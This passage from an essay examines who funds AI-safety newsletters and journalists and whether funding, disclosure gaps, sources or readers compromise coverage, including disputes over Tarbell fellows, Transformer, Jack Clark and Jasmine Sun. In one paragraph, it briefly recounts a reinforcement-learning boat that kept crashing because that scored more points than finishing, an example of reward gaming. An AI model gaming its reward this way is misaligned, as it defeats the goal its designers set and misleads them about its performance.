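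Ball's appointment doesn't prove that Hyperdimensional changed anyone's mind. He also worked at a think tank, and the new administration already disliked much of the regulation he had criticised. But officials considering him could first read more than a year of his arguments, which few job applicants can offer. The sceptic may be right that Ball's readers in government mostly agreed with him, but he still helped write national policy. After he left, he went back to the newsletter.

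## Whether funding compromises what the writers say

Critics of these newsletters' funding tend to conflate three claims. The first is that funders tell writers what to publish or leave out. The second is that funders pay people who already agree with them, so they never need to interfere (a selection effect). The third is that writers mislead readers by not disclosing who pays them.

Claims that funders dictate what writers say, that they choose writers who already agree with them, and that writers hide their funding each need different evidence. An email from a funder demanding changes would prove dictation, but a selection effect might leave no trace in any single article. A writer can also hide a funding tie that never affected the article. The clearest disputes involve journalists at large news organisations, though much of the money comes from the same few funders.

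### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the story. The reporter was a fellow of Tarbell, whose funders included the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI and appeared in the story. NBC quietly added a note about the connection.

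Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, answered that an editorial firewall keeps funders away from the fellows' work, and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He found it "telling" that OpenAI had attacked the reporting without addressing its findings. Coefficient Giving also said it was not involved in coverage decisions. People at NBC, Bloomberg and the Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. OpenAI declined to comment.

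All of these people had an interest in defending the arrangement, but it does make coverage hard for funders to dictate. Tarbell would have to get its instructions past NBC's editors, and the institute would have to get its own past Tarbell first. The institute also had little leverage, since Manifund records only $150,000 from it, less than 1% of Tarbell's income.

OpenAI was right about disclosure, though, and NBC evidently came to agree. Someone reading about a fight between OpenAI and the institute would want to know that the institute had helped pay the reporter.

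Transformer has less protection than NBC's fellow had, because one foundation provides most of its money and no outside newsroom edits its work. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* promises that funders neither choose nor review stories. Nobody has produced evidence that a funder broke that rule. But once Transformer leaves Tarbell, Hashim may be asking a foundation for money while deciding whether to criticise it.

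Lovely's work offers a rough test of whether funding softens a writer's coverage, and in this case it doesn't seem to have. Omidyar Network paid for his residency in the first half of 2025, when it already owned shares in Anthropic. That July, he reported on Obsolete that authors suing Anthropic over pirated books might win enough to put the company out of business. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

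The timing weakens this test, because Lovely's residency had just ended and he no longer had a stipend to lose. The article would have been better evidence if he had published it in March. It is also weak evidence about his other backer, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, unless that grant had already begun.

### Choosing people who already agree

Conservative critics have mostly made the selection argument. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It argued that many of the articles took angles popular in effective altruism, the movement most of Tarbell's donors have ties to. The programme had grown from seven fellows to sixteen in a year. Tarbell replied that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence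 and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

The Washington Examiner's review is weak evidence. The articles it listed covered chatbots that might encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, and the electricity that data centres use, which worry plenty of parents and teachers who have never heard of effective altruism. The Examiner did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who may well cover the same subjects. It also pointed out that negative headlines attract more readers, which would encourage any newsroom to run negative stories. A better test would compare Tarbell's fellows with colleagues on the same beat, or with applicants it turned down.

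A selection effect is still the most plausible of the three claims, particularly for Transformer. The publication openly starts from the view that AI might soon transform society and cause harm on a very large scale. Coefficient Giving believes much the same, and Hashim worked for effective altruist organisations before starting the newsletter. The foundation doesn't need to tell him what to write, because its money lets him hire reporters, while an equally good editor who thought the risks were overblown would have to find another funder. Even if every article in Transformer were honest, readers would still see more from one side of the debate.

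Tani was similarly torn about the fellowships. He credited the fellows with real scoops, some critical of OpenAI and Anthropic, but suggested that editors "think twice" about taking reporters paid by an outside group with an ideological view. His own employer, Semafor, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow but ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani also asked a leading thinker on media ethics for an opinion, but the person declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

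### Anthropic's rising share price

In 2026 critics began to argue that the money behind these warnings serves Anthropic in particular. Crozier (2026) made that charge in September in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Three days earlier, Bass (2026) had described on X how the funding might do this. Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, which pays for much of the AI safety field. As the shares rise, the foundation has more to give to groups such as Tarbell, so those groups have a financial stake in Anthropic's survival.

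Bass said the shares had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes at length a New York Times article from 19 November, which gives no exact figure but says the investment was expected to be worth billions. Critics have sometimes understated Coefficient Giving's support of Tarbell. 凤凰网 repeated a Fox News figure of $4.7 million, whereas Manifund counts $23.1 million.

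The financial link is real, and a collapse in Anthropic's shares would presumably leave Moskovitz with less to give away. But if funding compromised what people in AI safety say, we would expect them to go easy on Anthropic, and many don't. Moskovitz himself has publicly worried that Anthropic is moving too fast for society to control. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement.

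Mowshowitz has also criticized Anthropic. When a draft AI bill written by the company leaked in October, he judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). He thought Anthropic's safety culture was relatively strong but still inadequate. His criticism is some evidence against the claim that the movement exists to help Anthropic write the rules. It doesn't show that Coefficient Giving's grantees are uninfluenced by their funding, since Mowshowitz's own donors are anonymous.

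Transformer's call for Jensen Huang to resign led to a similar accusation. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) noted that the newsletter's main funder had money from an early Anthropic investor. It is hard to see how turmoil at Nvidia, which makes AI chips, would help that investor, and Hashim's stated reasons had nothing to do with Anthropic.

### Clark's essay and David Sacks

Import AI has the most obvious conflict of interest of the four, and Clark doesn't hide it. In October 2025 he published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. In it he compared the public to a child who turns on the light, hoping that a frightening shape is only a pile of clothes, and finds a real creature. He said that he was "deeply afraid", that AI systems were beginning to write parts of the tools used to build their successors, and that Anthropic's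 newest model showed more signs of being aware of its situation. He urged people to force AI companies to publish data on employment, users' mental health and misaligned systems.

Sacks replied on X the next day, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening politicians into passing rules that would suit it, and he blamed the company for state laws he said were hurting start-ups. He was still making the accusation in August 2026, after leaving his White House role, according to Fortune (2026).

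Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, would prefer one federal standard, and had backed California's transparency law, SB 53, only because Congress had not acted. He also argued for thresholds that would protect start-ups and compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine.

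Clark's reply answered the charge about start-ups fairly well, but he didn't address his own stake. Most of the people arguing had one. Sacks was a venture capitalist, and Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's side, ran a rival AI company. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", was a partner at a firm that had invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). These interests are a reason to check what they said, but they don't show who was right.

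Clark's fears seem sincere. One of his examples was a computer-controlled boat that kept crashing and catching fire because it scored more points that way than by finishing the race. He and Dario Amodei published that example in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI and Anthropic didn't yet exist. His stake in Anthropic therefore can't have caused his original worry, though it might affect which laws he now prefers.

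That stake has grown quickly. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Forbes's estimate of Clark's wealth as $3.7 billion, less than a quarter of the September figure. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but Clark would still keep about $3.1 billion on the September estimate. He might also care as much about the money he gives away as the money he keeps.

Readers can reasonably trust Clark on facts they can check, such as a benchmark score or what happened to the boat. Admissions that embarrass his employer also deserve some weight. He wrote that Anthropic and its rivals build systems they don't fully understand, which could put off customers who want reliable software. His warnings about how powerful AI will become are harder to judge, because they could also persuade investors to buy Anthropic's shares.

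He can't credibly claim to be neutral about a law that would bind Anthropic and its competitors, or about whether Anthropic deserves more trust than they do. He may be right about both, but readers also need someone else's judgment. They also can't tell what he leaves out. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 probably made this worse, since insiders at a public company can't freely publish information that might affect its share price.

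### Jasmine Sun's essay in the New York Times

The New York Times hired Jasmine Sun, who wrote a newsletter about AI and Silicon Valley culture, as an opinion writer in November 2026 (Editor and Publisher, *The New York Times announces new hires in Opinion*). On 18 November, the day after the announcement, the Times ran her essay on what Anthropic's employees believe, which drew on a year of conversations with them. Anthropic priced its initial public offering the same day.

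ZeroHedge, a financial blog, then accused the Times of leaving out a financial tie. According to 凤凰网, which relayed the accusation, Sun held a $50,000 residency from Omidyar Network in the first half of 2026. Omidyar Network had bought Anthropic shares for $1.5 million in March 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its assets. The shares were worth more than $55 million when trading opened. Sun's essay didn't mention the connection.

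Omidyar Network replied that its residents have full editorial independence. Critics had also brought up a Tarbell grant to Sun. Crosson said the grant had paid for an August article about data centres, which disclosed it, and that Tarbell hadn't funded the Times essay. ZeroHedge's report included no response from the Times. Nobody has reported evidence that a funder interfered with what Sun wrote.

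As the story spread, some critics overstated it. In *NYTimes*, published on the conservative site HotAir, Strom (2026) wrote of "Anthropic funding" behind the new writer. Sun's stipend came from Omidyar Network, an Anthropic shareholder, which is a much weaker tie than a payment from Anthropic itself. Omidyar Network (2026) had publicly announced the residency in January, with her name and subject. The organisation has committed more than $1.94 billion to projects, so its $55 million holding is a welcome gain but hardly its main purpose.

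The Times should still have included a sentence about Sun's tie to Omidyar Network, so that readers could decide how much it mattered. Omidyar Network had said that Sun would spend the residency examining the "communities, values, and subcultures" of the AI industry, and her essay was about the beliefs of one AI company's staff. If she had really been talking to them for a year, she must have done some of that work while Omidyar Network was paying her. She also asked in the essay whether Anthropic could keep to its safety mission as a public company, just as investors were deciding whether to buy.

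### What the rules cover

Transformer has the most detailed conflict-of-interest rules of the four newsletters. Staff can't own shares in companies they cover or funds that specialise in AI, though they can own broad index funds. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company directly, and has to disclose the relationship when writing about its competitors. Freelancers only have to tell their editor about a conflict, and the editor decides whether readers need to know.

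Casey Newton covers Anthropic in his newsletter, Platformer, and tells readers that his fiancé works there. Under Transformer's rules, he would have to stop covering the company. But Transformer can give the story to another reporter, while a newsletter with only one writer would have to leave out one of the most important companies in AI. Disclosure is probably the better choice for a solo writer, as long as it appears in each relevant article and not just on a page that few subscribers visit.

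One gap in Transformer's rules is that reporters don't have to disclose friendships. This is understandable, since a full list would be absurd in such a small field, but a friend at an AI company could influence a reporter more than owning a few shares in the company would.

The other, more serious gap is that Transformer's disclosure rules don't mention companies in which its funders own shares. Transformer promises to disclose the relationship when it reports on its funders or interviews their staff, but a reporter could write about Anthropic without mentioning Moskovitz's investment and stay within the rules. Critics objected to the same omission in Sun's essay, but here the investment is much larger and the funder pays for most of the publication.

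Sources can also put pressure on a writer. Mowshowitz lets people take remarks off the record after they have made them. Transformer expects its reporters and sources to agree on terms before they talk, and its reporters can accept or refuse later requests. Mowshowitz's rule must make staff at AI companies more willing to speak to him, which helps explain how he knows so much about those companies. But it also lets an official or executive withdraw an awkward remark without readers ever knowing about it.

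Mowshowitz also discloses the least about his income. Transformer names its funders, so critics can attack it for them, but outsiders can't tell whether any of Mowshowitz's donors or consulting clients own shares in an AI company. His assurances about his donors are believable because he is blunt about every large AI company, but readers can't verify them.

### Pressure from readers

Living on subscriptions would remove most of these conflicts but create another. Henry Farrell, the academic who writes Programmable Mutter, argues that paying readers exert pressure too. A writer who depends on them may drift towards telling them what they want to hear, which is known as audience capture. This can happen without any reader complaining, if the writer notices which posts bring in subscriptions and which are followed by cancellations.

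A writer whose paying readers worry about AI might lose a good part of the year's income by saying that the danger now looks much smaller, but would lose nothing by publishing another alarming post. A writer who had built an audience by mocking such fears could lose income by starting to take them seriously. A foundation might react just as badly to a change of mind, but usually only when the grant came up for renewal, and the writer would at least know who had withdrawn the money.

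Audience capture is hard to measure in the four newsletters. When Clark changed his mind about self-improving AI, his forecast became more dramatic, which his readers may have enjoyed, but he gave new test results as his reason. Transformer and Import AI would lose little money from cancelled subscriptions. Mowshowitz would lose more, though he has other income. He also reads his readers' comments and cares what they think, so wanting their approval could influence him even if he didn't need their money.
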